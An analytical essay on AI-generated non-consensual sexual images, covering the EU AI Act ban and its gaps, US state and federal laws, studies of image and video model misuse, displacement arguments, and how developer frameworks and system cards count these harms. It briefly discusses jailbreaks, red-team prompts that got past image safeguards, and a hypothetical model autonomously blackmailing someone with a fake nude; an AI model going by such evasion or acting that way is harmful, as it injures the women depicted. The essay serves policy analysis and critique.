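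A host can respond to a report of misuse by changing its filter the same day. Recital 12 requires corrective measures only if they are reasonable given how the provider released the system, so a developer of open weights may only have to fix its next version and stop distributing the old one. Critics could object that this rewards the developer for choosing a form of release that made correction impossible. A haulage firm that removed the brakes from its lorries could not excuse itself by saying that they were now impractical to stop. The developer can reply that openness has benefits, whereas there is no good reason to remove brakes. Regulators could answer the objection by requiring stronger safeguards before release from developers who won't be able to correct their models afterwards.

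The rules also apply to systems that were already on the market on December 2, which must comply from that date, according to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, an independent guide to the law. For a hosted model, that means updating the service. A developer of open weights can take down its own download page, but other people's copies will stay in circulation.

### Bikini edits

Many of the pictures in the Grok episode showed women in bikinis or underwear. Recital 12 leaves most such pictures outside the ban. It excludes realistic pictures of partly naked people that show no explicit activity and reveal no intimate parts, which it defines as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts or nipples.

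Article 5 therefore allows a model's provider to fulfil a user's request for an image of a colleague in an ordinary bikini. An image of the colleague in a transparent bikini would probably fall under the ban, and one in a thong might too, depending on whether a court thinks it leaves the buttocks exposed. X's own rule of January 2026 against revealing clothing was, as written, stricter than the law that followed.

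Children may have no more protection from such edits than adults do. Point (bb) uses the definition of child sexual abuse material in a 2011 EU directive, which covers explicit conduct and pictures of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. An edit that puts a schoolgirl in a bikini could fall outside that definition too, unless her pose amounts to explicit conduct.

If the aim is to protect a right against the sexual use of one's likeness, this ban is too narrow. A man who generates an image of his colleague in a bikini and a submissive pose, and posts it beneath her own photograph, is using her likeness sexually whether or not her nipples show. An explicit cartoon of a classmate is also a sexual use of their likeness, but the ban leaves it out too because it isn't realistic.

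There are practical reasons to draw the line at anatomy. Shops use AI to show customers how swimwear would look on them, and recital 12 mentions such "try-on applications" as legitimate. A classifier can detect a bare breast far more reliably than a degrading intention. "Sexualised" is also a loose word, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate's count showed.

Legislators could have dealt with the swimwear shop by requiring consent, since a customer who uploads her own photograph agrees to the result and the colleague does not. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann proposed that apps and general models obtain consent before creating any picture of a real person, except for art and satire. Their rule would cover the bikini edit, but also a birthday card showing a friend as an astronaut. A narrower rule could require consent only for edits that remove clothing or replace it with underwear or swimwear.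 It would miss some sexual poses but stop the most common request, and nobody would have to judge the user's motives.

### Criticism from both sides

People who worry about free expression can point to the vague terms in Article 5. A company cannot know what a regulator will consider reasonable, adequate or significant, and it faces a very large fine if it guesses wrong. The cheapest response is to refuse all nudity, including drawings of invented characters, which the law does not ban. Recital 14's assurance that the ban is narrow does not remove that incentive.

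Satire is another difficulty. Recital 12 protects artistic nudes that are not realistic, but Article 5 has no exception for a photorealistic nude of a politician made to mock him. That choice is defensible, because women in politics are frequent targets and abusers could easily call their pictures jokes. But it also prohibits some political commentary that would be lawful as a painting.

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann supported the ban but feared that early drafts would make developers of open models liable for anything users did with them. They argued that nobody can rule out jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and that the ban should cover only systems without adequate safeguards. The final text addresses much of their concern, but it still requires providers to prepare for foreseeable jailbreaks and respond when people report others.

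The ban also has a gap for existing intimate material, because a new paragraph 1b excludes edits that do not make such material more revealing or explicit. Recital 12 gives changing the background and adding a text heading as examples. So someone could take a leaked nude, place the woman in front of her workplace and add her name, and the provider of the editing tool would not have broken this rule. These changes could do her more harm than the original picture. Other laws may cover the person who makes or posts the result.

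Enforcement has barely begun. Researchers for Green members of the European Parliament checked the ten most popular nudification sites on the afternoon the ban took effect and could still reach nine, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had received over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. A first-day check reveals little about how the law will work after a year. But the one site that had disappeared was subject to Estonian law, which suggests that operators European authorities can easily reach may comply first.

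On the same day, the European Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta to explain how nudification apps reach users through their services and what the companies have done about it. An anonymous operator abroad may ignore a fine, but it will lose customers if people can no longer find its app.

### American laws on publication and on developers

The TAKE IT DOWN Act applies at a later stage, once someone publishes an image. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images without consent, and it requires platforms to remove them on request. Neither provision covers a person who makes an image and keeps it private. IAPP's *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement* explains that the removal duty applies to services that primarily provide a forum for material from users. A developer that only publishes a model would not normally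 fit that description.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directs victims to a complaints website if a platform misses the 48-hour deadline. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reports that the agency has also written to 12 nudification sites, accusing them of having no process for requesting removal. A site could address that accusation by adding a removal form while continuing to sell the pictures.

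Minnesota banned nudification services to prevent such images from being made. The ban took effect on August 1, 2026, and the penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI sued, arguing that the law restricts constitutionally protected speech. A district judge refused to suspend it, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to ask and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. On October 2, a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, but this does not settle whether the law is constitutional.

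People with nothing to sell also oppose the Minnesota law. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemns nudification apps and Grok's conduct but considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. He also thinks a badly drafted ban lets Musk present himself as a defender of free speech.

Arkansas' *An Act Concerning Deepfake Visual Material of a Sexual Nature* (Act 827, 2025) makes it a crime to knowingly create or distribute a convincing nude or sexual deepfake of an identifiable person without consent. It also allows the state's attorney general to sue the image generator's developer or provider if it had no reasonable safeguards against such material. Unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act, Act 827 covers unpublished images.

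The attorney general can bring such a case only if a "prompt-based" generator produced all or most of the picture. A defendant might argue that an app with an upload button and no text box is not prompt-based, though the app may be sending a hidden prompt to a model. If that argument succeeded, the attorney general could sue the maker of a general image generator but not the operator of an upload-only nudification app.

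Victims can sue too, and the part of the act that covers their claims does not mention safeguards. Read literally, it could let a victim recover damages from a developer whose technology made the picture, even if the developer's precautions were excellent. A court might decide that the legislature meant the condition about safeguards to apply to both kinds of case. If the court did not, victims would have someone to claim from when they cannot identify the user, but a small developer of an open model could face claims over pictures it had no way of preventing.

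## Whether one developer's restraint changes anything

A developer can accept some responsibility for what users do and still argue that withholding a model would protect nobody, because anyone who wants to make a fake nude from a photograph already has the tools. Whether that is true depends on the model's marginal risk, which is the harm its release would add to what people would do with existing tools. The argument also assumes that it isn't wrong to supply something people would have got elsewhere.

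### Six steps for judging what a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models, and apply them to sexual images made without consent:

1. Identify the threat. Individuals and online groups make sexual images of people they know and of public figures.
2. Describe the risk without open models. People have long used Photoshop for this, and by 2020 users of a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had made over 100,000 sexualised images of women.
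3. Describe the existing defences. Platforms can remove pictures, and a nonprofit coordinates removal between them, but the older software runs on ordinary computers and has spread widely.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Users can adapt an open model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the adapted version, people without skill find it much easier to use than Photoshop.
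5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Nobody can stop general image models from spreading when many of them run on a phone or laptop, but hosting sites can remove versions tailored for abuse.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assume that people will go on misusing models already in circulation even if future ones have strong safeguards.

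They concluded that open models add considerably to the risk of such images and that good defences seem hard to find. But they rated the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws as low, because in early 2024 they knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models for this. They also reviewed seven published studies of misuse and found that six had skipped at least one step or completed it only in part.

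Whether one developer's restraint changes anything depends heavily on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues compared open models with Photoshop and early face-swapping software. A developer releasing an image model today could compare it with the open models people already have and find a much smaller difference. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the first measures what open image models have added as a class, while the second measures what one more model would add.

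If every developer uses the second comparison, a large increase can go uncounted. Suppose ten releases in a row each raise the number of victims by 5%. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model added little, but the ten releases together raise the number by 63%.

### The argument premise by premise

Written out in full, the developer's argument looks like this:

1. People who want to make these images can already do so with other tools.
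2. Anyone who would misuse the new model would otherwise use one of those tools, and would make as many pictures, just as convincing.
3. So the release adds no victims.
4. A developer has a reason to hold back, or to add a safeguard, only if doing so would spare somebody.
5. So the developer has no such reason.

The first premise is true, but the second is much less plausible, because tools differ in price, realism and the skill they require, and some people will go to more trouble than others. A boy who would tap a button in an app he already has may never install special software. Nudification apps had existed for years when Grok began altering other people's photographs on request, yet users had it make enormous numbers of sexualised pictures of women. Some of those users would have gone to an app instead, but it is hard to believe that nearly all would have.

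The second premise also has to hold almost without exception. If a safeguard blocks *N* abusive pictures and a share *r* of them get made with another tool anyway, the safeguard prevents

*N* × (1 − *r*).

If a developer blocks 10,000 pictures and 90% of them get made elsewhere, it still prevents 1,000. It prevents none only if *r*, the share made elsewhere, is 100%. Nobody seems to have measured *r* for any image model, so a developer that assumes it is 100% is guessing.

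The argument can also count against the benefits of a release. If other tools are good enough for abusers, they may be good enough for most other users too, so the new model would add little benefit either. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to weigh the added benefit against the added harm. The two can differ in size, however, because a new model might be far better than existing tools at designing posters but no better at making convincing nude pictures.

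### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

The best evidence that a developer's choices affect misuse comes from three generations of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion. The company trained the first versions (1.x), released between August and October 2022, on loosely filtered web images that included pornography and some child sexual abuse material. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, it filtered adult content out of the training data. Users complained, and some abandoned the new version because it could not produce nudity. SDXL followed in July 2023, apparently without such strict filtering.

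Kamachee and colleagues compared the three on Civitai, a site where people share image models and pictures made with them. They searched for three words associated with sexual content and added up the results for each generation. They also compared the number of user-fine-tuned variants tagged as sexual with the number of harmless ones.

| Generation | Adult content in training data | Search hits for sexual content | Variants tagged as sexual | Sexual variants per harmless one |
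|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | Weakly filtered | Over 179,000 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| 2.x | Filtered out | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | Over 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The large totals are imprecise, but the errors could not explain a gap between 179,000 and 128. Civitai displays at most 100,000 results for a search, so the true figures for 1.x and probably SDXL are higher, and a picture that matches two of the search words may count twice.

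Search hits are only a proxy for abuse. For legal and ethical reasons, Kamachee and colleagues did not look for images of real victims. They assumed that models often used for sexual content are also often used for abuse. But a hit may be a cartoon, an invented character or a picture of someone who consented to it. The searches also miss everything people make and keep on their own computers.

Kamachee and colleagues warn that changes in the models' design or in the community's preferences may explain part of the difference. Judging by the variant counts, general popularity seems to matter a great deal. Version 1.x had about 75,700 harmless variants and 0.49 sexual variants for each harmless one, whereas 2.x had only about 930 harmless variants. Users made about 80 times fewer harmless variants of 2.x and about 200 times fewer sexual ones. Most of the drop in sexual variants came from people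 ignoring 2.x altogether, but the number of sexual variants per harmless one also fell by about 60%.

The filter may have made 2.x unpopular, since users also found the version poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. If so, the filter discouraged sexual use but also made the model less useful to other users. The return of sexual content with SDXL is weaker evidence about filtering, because Stability AI did not report how much sexual material the training data contained. Kamachee and colleagues had to infer that the company had relaxed its filter.

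The comparison shows that a developer can produce a model that people seldom use for sexual content, but not that the filter in 2.x reduced the number of victims. The weights of 1.x were already public, so anyone who disliked the new version could keep using the old one. Restraint might have achieved more if Stability AI had kept it up. If SDXL had been as unsuitable for sexual content as 2.x, abusers who relied on the company's models would have had only 2022 technology.

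### A few models behind most of the abuse

The same researchers found a similar concentration in video. In October 2025 they identified ten popular families of open-weight video models and searched for them on Civitai, on a site that archives Civitai's models, and in six Reddit forums. Two families, Wan from the Chinese company Alibaba and Stable Video Diffusion from Stability AI, accounted for 86% of the hits in the three sexual forums and 40% in the three general ones.

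On Civitai, Wan had made 94% of the sexual videos found, but also 91% of the harmless ones, so its share there mainly reflects its popularity. All these percentages cover only the ten families and leave out hosted models. Alibaba says it removed inappropriate content from Wan's training data, but like most of the other developers, it reports little about its safeguards, so it is impossible to tell why the filtering did so little.

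Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied abusive images and videos directly rather than through a proxy. They collected material posted over 41 days in early 2026 on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask each other for sexual images. They identified 24,105 synthetic sexual images and videos and used a commercial detector to estimate which model had made each one. Wan accounted for 66.5% of the videos, and the next most common model family for 7.3%. Stable Diffusion models, including SDXL, accounted for 42.4% of the fully generated images.

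Such detectors make mistakes. Cui and colleagues left out photographs in which only the clothing had changed, because the detector often classified those as real. But for video, two quite different methods point to the same family of models, which makes it more likely that the searches by Kamachee and colleagues measured something relevant to abuse.

A developer whose models are used to make two thirds of the videos can hardly call its influence negligible. But a large market share does not prove that the developer's restraint would have prevented much harm. If the next best model is nearly as good, most users could switch to it. To estimate how many victims a safer Wan would have spared, researchers would need to know how much slower, harder to use or less convincing the alternatives were.

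The 4chan study also gives a reason to doubt that new tools merely replace old ones. People who were not celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Part of that difference arises because one of the sites in the earlier research allowed only pictures of celebrities. But older methods also worked best with many photographs of the same person, whereas newer ones need only one. A woman with few pictures online was probably safer before the newer tools, even though people could already make fakes of film stars.

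### The cat-out-of-the-bag argument

Kamachee and colleagues answer the claim that restraint is now pointless, which they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, by comparing it to online piracy. Anyone determined enough can find a pirated film, but according to research they cite, removing links to pirated content from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%. They suggest that small obstacles might have a larger effect on sexual images because many of the people who make these images are teenagers with little technical skill.

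The comparison is imperfect. Someone who gives up looking for a pirated film can buy it legally, but a man who wants a nude picture of his colleague without her consent has no legal alternative. He has to give up or keep searching, and the research on piracy does not show which he will do. A few search engines also control how most people find films, so each has more influence than a typical model developer.

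Other parts of the reply depend less on how determined abusers are. Safeguards stop a model from producing sexual images by accident. They also help the law single out people who deliberately defeat them. And if well-known companies refuse to make such images, using a tool that makes them remains a marginal activity and doesn't become a normal part of using an app.

Kamachee and colleagues also argue that early choices have lasting effects. The dataset used for the first Stable Diffusion models appeared in March 2022. In December 2023, a researcher reported finding child sexual abuse material in it. Its makers published a cleaned version in August 2024, but people still use models trained on the original. This is a good argument for care when a new capability first appears, but a weaker one for restraint by a developer whose model does only what many others already do.

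### What happened after bans and closures

The history of websites that host this material gives more support to the sceptics. In February 2018 Reddit banned a forum with over 90,000 subscribers where people exchanged sexual deepfakes of celebrities. According to Ding and colleagues, many members moved to a new site, MrDeepFakes, which became the largest of its kind. They compare efforts to prevent such images to whack-a-mole, because when one image, model or app disappears, another takes its place.

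Civitai's experience was similar. In May 2025, after new regulation and pressure from payment companies, it banned models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses. The news site 404 Media called this a major blow to the makers of non-consensual pornography. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models. Kamachee and colleagues report that some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the site for making pornographic images of female celebrities, although Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without explicit consent.

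In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) tracked such movements across eight model-sharing sites. They identified 23,947 models whose makers advertised them for purposes the sites prohibit or restrict, and found that 12% were still available after the original site banned them. They also saw a mass move to an archive site on April 24, 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules in an earlier round.

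The 12% figure is a share of all the models in the study, not of the banned ones, so it does not measure how often a ban works. Banned models that vanished would not be counted in it. Wang and colleagues classed only 935 of the 23,947 models as made for real people's likenesses, so most have nothing to do with identifiable victims. In the 4chan study, nearly all the sexual models that users shared on 4chan came through one archive, and 63% of the models shared through it had been deleted from their original site at least once.

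In July 2026 AI Forensics published an investigation of Hugging Face, where users can run many models in a web browser through free demonstration pages. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports that only 3% of the popular pages audited checked the pictures they produced, and that none checked what users put in. Seven of the nine leading image-editing models removed a woman's clothes from an AI-generated test photograph on a plain request. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

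To measure demand, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up image-editing pages that recorded requests but returned only an error message. In a week they received 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or sexualise a person in an uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. A minor was the target in 6.7% of the sexual requests. Only 3.6% of all requests concerned a recognisable person.

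Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a minimum, because they had not advertised the pages as sexual. It could also be too high, since people who got an error message might have reworded their request and tried again. They also could not tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people. The high share would make sense if ordinary users go to ChatGPT or Gemini while people whom those services refuse look elsewhere. That would be displacement, but Hugging Face could then make a considerable difference, because it runs these pages on its own infrastructure and could filter what they produce.

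### Three forums after a new law

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened after two events in spring 2025. On April 28, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, making it almost certain to become law. A week later, MrDeepFakes closed, saying that a critical service provider had withdrawn. The researchers examined 4chan and two other forums, which they left unnamed to avoid sending visitors there.

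To estimate what would have happened on each forum without these events, they combined activity in other pornographic sections into a weighted average that had closely followed the deepfake section until April. Any later gap between the two was their estimate of the effect. They then repeated the calculation for sections that the events should not have affected, to see how often a gap that large arose anyway.

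Activity rose on all three forums. The 4chan board received about 3,300 more posts a week than expected. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts there, 86% asked for synthetic sexual images of somebody. The second forum gained 737 posts and 111 newly active contributors a week in its deepfake section, and the third gained 103 posts and 11 contributors in its section for AI-generated material. The third forum's sections for fakes and for celebrities showed no clear change.

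These results are good evidence that the two events did not suppress activity on the three forums. They are much weaker evidence that the events caused the increase. AI tools were improving throughout the period, which would have encouraged people to make deepfakes but not other kinds of pornography, and the method cannot separate that trend from the effect of the law. On the second forum, the rise began in March, before the vote. The 4chan comparison had only ten sections, so even the most extreme result possible would arise by chance one time in ten.

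People leaving MrDeepFakes probably account for only part of the growth. That site accumulated 48,734 posts in about seven years, or about 134 a week on average, and the second forum alone gained posts at more than five times that rate. Unless MrDeepFakes had become far busier towards the end, many of the new posts must have come from elsewhere.

The study also tested the law before platforms had to remove images, and the law does not cover making an image or supplying the tools. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that forum users knew this and continued the activities the law did not cover. Stricter enforcement, or a law aimed at tools, might have a different effect.

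Almost all this evidence of displacement concerns sites that removed models or pictures after people had copied them, or that closed and left their users free to go elsewhere. A developer deciding what to train and publish is in a different position, because nobody can re-upload a model that never existed. Cui and colleagues similarly advise hosting sites to concentrate on keeping harmful models from appearing at all. The evidence from the forums cannot show whether another developer would publish an equally capable model instead.

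### Whether "someone else would have" is an excuse

Suppose displacement were complete, so that every abuser whom one developer turned away got the same picture from a rival's model. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). His examples include a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because somebody else would otherwise take it, and a country that sells arms for the same reason.

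Glover judged acts largely by their consequences, so he took the excuse seriously when it is true. But he thought people often overlook side effects, such as the example they set for others. A well-known company that releases an image model without safeguards may make it easier for the next company to do the same, even if its own release creates no additional victims this year.

Glover also distinguished this excuse from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his best-known example, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit takes one bowl, each has harmed someone. If each takes one bean from every bowl, no bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, yet the villagers still go hungry. He concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm. The ten developers who each add 5% to the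 number of victims are in a similar position.

Derek Parfit extended this reasoning to cases in which one person's act makes no difference at all. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. If each were excused because the man would have died anyway, neither would have done anything wrong, although together they killed him. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. Similarly, two developers who each release an unsafe model cannot both be excused by the other's release.

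This answer is more convincing when the set of developers is small. If thousands of anonymous programmers could each supply an equally good tool, one company's membership of the group would be little guide to what it should do. But few organisations have the resources to train a leading video model, and the evidence suggests that a handful of model families produce most of the abusive videos. Their developers could plausibly prevent much of the harm if they all acted differently.

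One can also reject the fourth premise without appealing to groups. It would be wrong for a pharmacist to sell poison to a man who has said he will use it on his wife, even if the shop next door would certainly sell it to him. She has a reason not to take part in the killing, whether or not her refusal saves anyone. A developer's part in the abuse is less direct, but if it knows that users regularly use a feature to digitally undress women, it too has some reason not to provide that feature, even if a competitor will.

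The obvious objection is that such a refusal keeps the developer blameless but helps nobody. If withholding a model deprived a disabled artist of her only way to work and spared no victim, the developer would be harming her to protect its own record. This is a strong objection to withholding a useful model altogether, but a much weaker one to a filter that doesn't affect her work.

Developers sometimes say that if they do not release a model, somebody less careful will. Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job at a laboratory that makes them, and knows that if he declines, the job will go to a man who would pursue the work more enthusiastically. A utilitarian would probably tell George to accept. Williams thought this reasoning ignored George's integrity because it treated his deepest commitments as just one more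 preference to weigh.

Even for someone who disagrees with Williams, the only reason to accept the utilitarian's advice is that George would do less damage than his replacement. A developer can make the same case for releasing an image model with good safeguards, since people who use it might otherwise choose a rival's model that has none. The case fails if the developer leaves the safeguards out, because its model would then be no safer than the rival's.

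## How developers' policies count these harms

Large AI companies explain how they handle dangerous uses of their models in two kinds of document, frontier safety frameworks and content rules. In a frontier safety framework, a company names a few catastrophic risks and commits to testing new models for them and holding back any model that is too dangerous. Content rules cover almost everything else, including sexual images made without consent. They include usage policies for customers, specifications of how a model should behave, and system cards, which report the tests a company ran before a release. A company can therefore ban such images outright without having published a threshold at which it would hold back a model because of them.

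### OpenAI's thresholds for severe harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI uses it to track three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal requirements in California and the EU. It says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

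The 2026 threshold is much lower. Severe harm now includes a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI applies this definition to four categories, none of which covers sexual images: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as election interference; and loss of control over a model.

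For the risks it lists, OpenAI's framework does set a rule for when to withhold a model. The company sorts capabilities into tiers and tests whether a new model has reached the next one. It has sometimes treated a model as having reached a higher tier because it could not rule that out. If the risk that remains after safeguards is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added more safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why, and what could make that judgement out of date.

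Adding sexual images to the list would probably change little, because the threshold applies to a single incident. Suppose 20,000 men each use a model to make nude pictures of a different woman, and each woman's loss is worth $50,000. The losses total $1 billion, but they come from 20,000 separate incidents, each far below the threshold. If 60 victims in different towns took their own lives, their deaths would also count as separate incidents. OpenAI's definition only "includes" these figures, so the company could decide that some other harm is severe enough, but it doesn't have to.

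The older definition has no such condition, and it covers grave injury as well as death. If severe psychological harm counts as grave injury, a popular image model could plausibly cause grave injury to thousands of women. In practice, OpenAI does not have to decide whether such harm counts, because it tests only for the three kinds of capability it tracks.

Ethical theories about adding up claims don't explain why it should matter whether the harm happens in one incident. Someone who adds up everyone's claims would count 60 deaths the same whether they happened together or apart, and so would someone who compares individual claims, since each victim loses as much either way. The best reason for requiring a single incident is practical, since a company can notice the first few of many separate incidents and act before the rest, but can't do this with one attack that kills 60 people.

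### Why sexual images are not on the list

OpenAI set five criteria for the risks it tracks when it revised its risk framework in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

Sexual images made without consent meet at least three of these criteria. The harm is more than plausible, since people already make such images in large numbers. Developers can measure how often a model produces them, although the law limits such tests for images of children. The harm is also hard to reverse, because a victim can never confirm that every copy is gone.

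Whether the harm is new depends on the baseline. People faked nude photographs long before generative AI, so a developer could say that a new model adds nothing. But for biological and chemical weapons, one of OpenAI's tiers depends on whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. An editor that can undress anyone from one photograph would clearly add to what a novice could do with those tools, which predate the 2022 release of Stable Diffusion. A fixed baseline would also keep each release in a series from seeming harmless just because it adds little to the previous one.

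The remaining criterion is severity, which OpenAI defines by deaths, injuries and economic damage. Sexual images are therefore missing from the list mainly because of this definition, and much less because the harm is speculative, old or reversible.

A risk can move between a developer's safety framework and its terms of service. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a risk to test for before release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said it would rely on monitoring for violations and on its terms of service, which restrict use in political campaigns and lobbying. A year later, OpenAI included harmful manipulation in its new framework. It still calls its approach to this risk exploratory, has set no detailed tiers for it, and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. A framework can therefore list a harm without setting a rule for when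 that harm should stop a release.

The loss-of-control category covers a model acting on its own in ways that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did the same. It would include a model that blackmailed a woman with a fake nude without being instructed to, but not a man who used the model to blackmail her, even if thousands of other men did so too.

Even OpenAI's rules on catastrophic risks, the gravest it recognises, allow exceptions. Fortune also reported that the company would consider releasing a model with a "critical" level of risk if a rival had already released a similar one. This exception relies on the argument from displacement.

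### Frameworks at the other large developers

The *Frontier Governance Framework* is also the document that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires from large developers of frontier models. The act's definition of catastrophic risk applies to all of them, so it gives Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI no more reason than OpenAI to include sexual images. The frameworks that these four companies had published by 2025 focused on weapons, cyberattacks and, in most cases, AI that speeds up its own development or escapes control. None had a separate category for sexual images of real people.

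A developer can go further than the law by adding a category to its framework or by applying the framework to models the law does not cover. The second option matters for image generators because legal definitions of a frontier model depend on the computing power used in training, and image generators usually need far less than the largest text models. OpenAI notes that its older framework does not depend on such legal limits, and it has used that framework to assess its image models.

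### What the content rules forbid

Content rules restrict what a model may produce much more than the frameworks do. Google bans sexually explicit content and OpenAI bans altering a person's image without consent, according to a summary by the website Legal Service India. OpenAI admitted relaxing some of its limits on images of adult bodies in 2025.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which it rewrote in October 2026, describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the boundaries, companies that build on its models direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

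A woman whose colleague uploads her photograph has no place in this order, because she gives the model no instructions. Her protection comes from the boundaries OpenAI has fixed and the model's judgement about people other than the user. Two of OpenAI's values should help her. Minimizing harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. But both are too general to settle how much the harm to her should count against the user's wishes.

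Children have firmer protection, which works like a right that no benefit can outweigh. The February 2025 Spec prohibited all sexual content involving minors, even when a user supplied the material and only asked for changes to it. It allowed erotica in suitable contexts, and the rule for adults depends on context and consent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so a major change to these rules seems unlikely.

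OpenAI also commits to putting the safety of teenagers who use its models first, even where this may conflict with other goals. This shows that a developer can write firm protection for one group into its content rules. But the rule protects teenagers as users, and a woman shown in a nudified image is usually not the user who made it.

Rules on public figures have loosened, at least outside sexual content. AI video companies once kept public figures off limits, but by late 2025 platforms were making it normal to depict them, according to CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025). A complete ban on depicting named politicians or actors is easy to enforce, but a company that allows harmless pictures of them has to tell those apart from degrading ones.

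xAI has allowed more sexual content than its main competitors. It offers sexual images and videos of adults as a feature, and its limits concern real people. After the outcry in January, X barred users from having Grok's account put real people in revealing clothing.

### A safety test without a pass mark

ChatGPT Images 2.5, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, shows most clearly how the two kinds of rule work together. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) reported that it was much better than its predecessor at keeping people looking like themselves. The same improvement makes fakes more convincing. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that without safeguards, the model's greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes, including sexual ones.

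One AI system reads each request before it reaches the image model, and another examines any uploaded picture together with the instructions. OpenAI then checks the finished image before the user sees it. To test these safeguards, the company wrote prompts designed to get forbidden images. Of the sexual prompts, 0.52% produced an unsafe image with the stronger of the two new models, as noted above, compared with 1.04% with the other and 2.07% with the previous generation.

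These percentages are consistent with a set of only 193 prompts, of which one, two and four, respectively, got past the safeguards. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in unsafe images is statistically significant. With one failure in 193, the true failure rate on prompts like these could be nearly 3%. The safeguards probably did not get worse, but the test is too small to show that they improved.

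The results also show how much depends on filters. For the stronger model, the safeguards blocked 89.1% of the prompts in the sexual category, and 10.4% led to a harmless picture. In the violence category, 16.3% were blocked and 83.1% led to a harmless picture.

OpenAI does not break down its results for sexual content by who appears in the pictures, so a nude of an invented man and a nude of a real schoolgirl would each count as one failure. The "other" category, which had failure rates of 1.64% and 1.53%, combines fake or compromising pictures of real people with religious satire and attempts to trick the model. The company runs additional tests for risks to minors but does not report the results. Readers therefore cannot tell from the card whether the safeguards protect women as well as they protect men, or private people as well as famous ones.

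OpenAI treated biology and hacking differently. It asked the image models to answer scientific and technical questions by drawing a picture that showed their working and final answer, then graded the answers. Neither model reached the "High" threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*, but OpenAI applied the safeguards for a High-capability model in biology as a precaution.

For sexual images, the card gives no failure rate at which OpenAI would have delayed the launch. If OpenAI has an internal limit, outsiders can't hold the company to it without knowing what it is. They know that 0.52% was low enough to release the model, but not whether 5% would have been too high.

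### What outside testers found

Several outside tests suggest that when a product fails, the company usually changes its safeguards and keeps the product available. In December 2025, WIRED found that image tools from Google and OpenAI could still turn photographs of clothed women into bikini deepfakes (The Star, Kenya, 2025).

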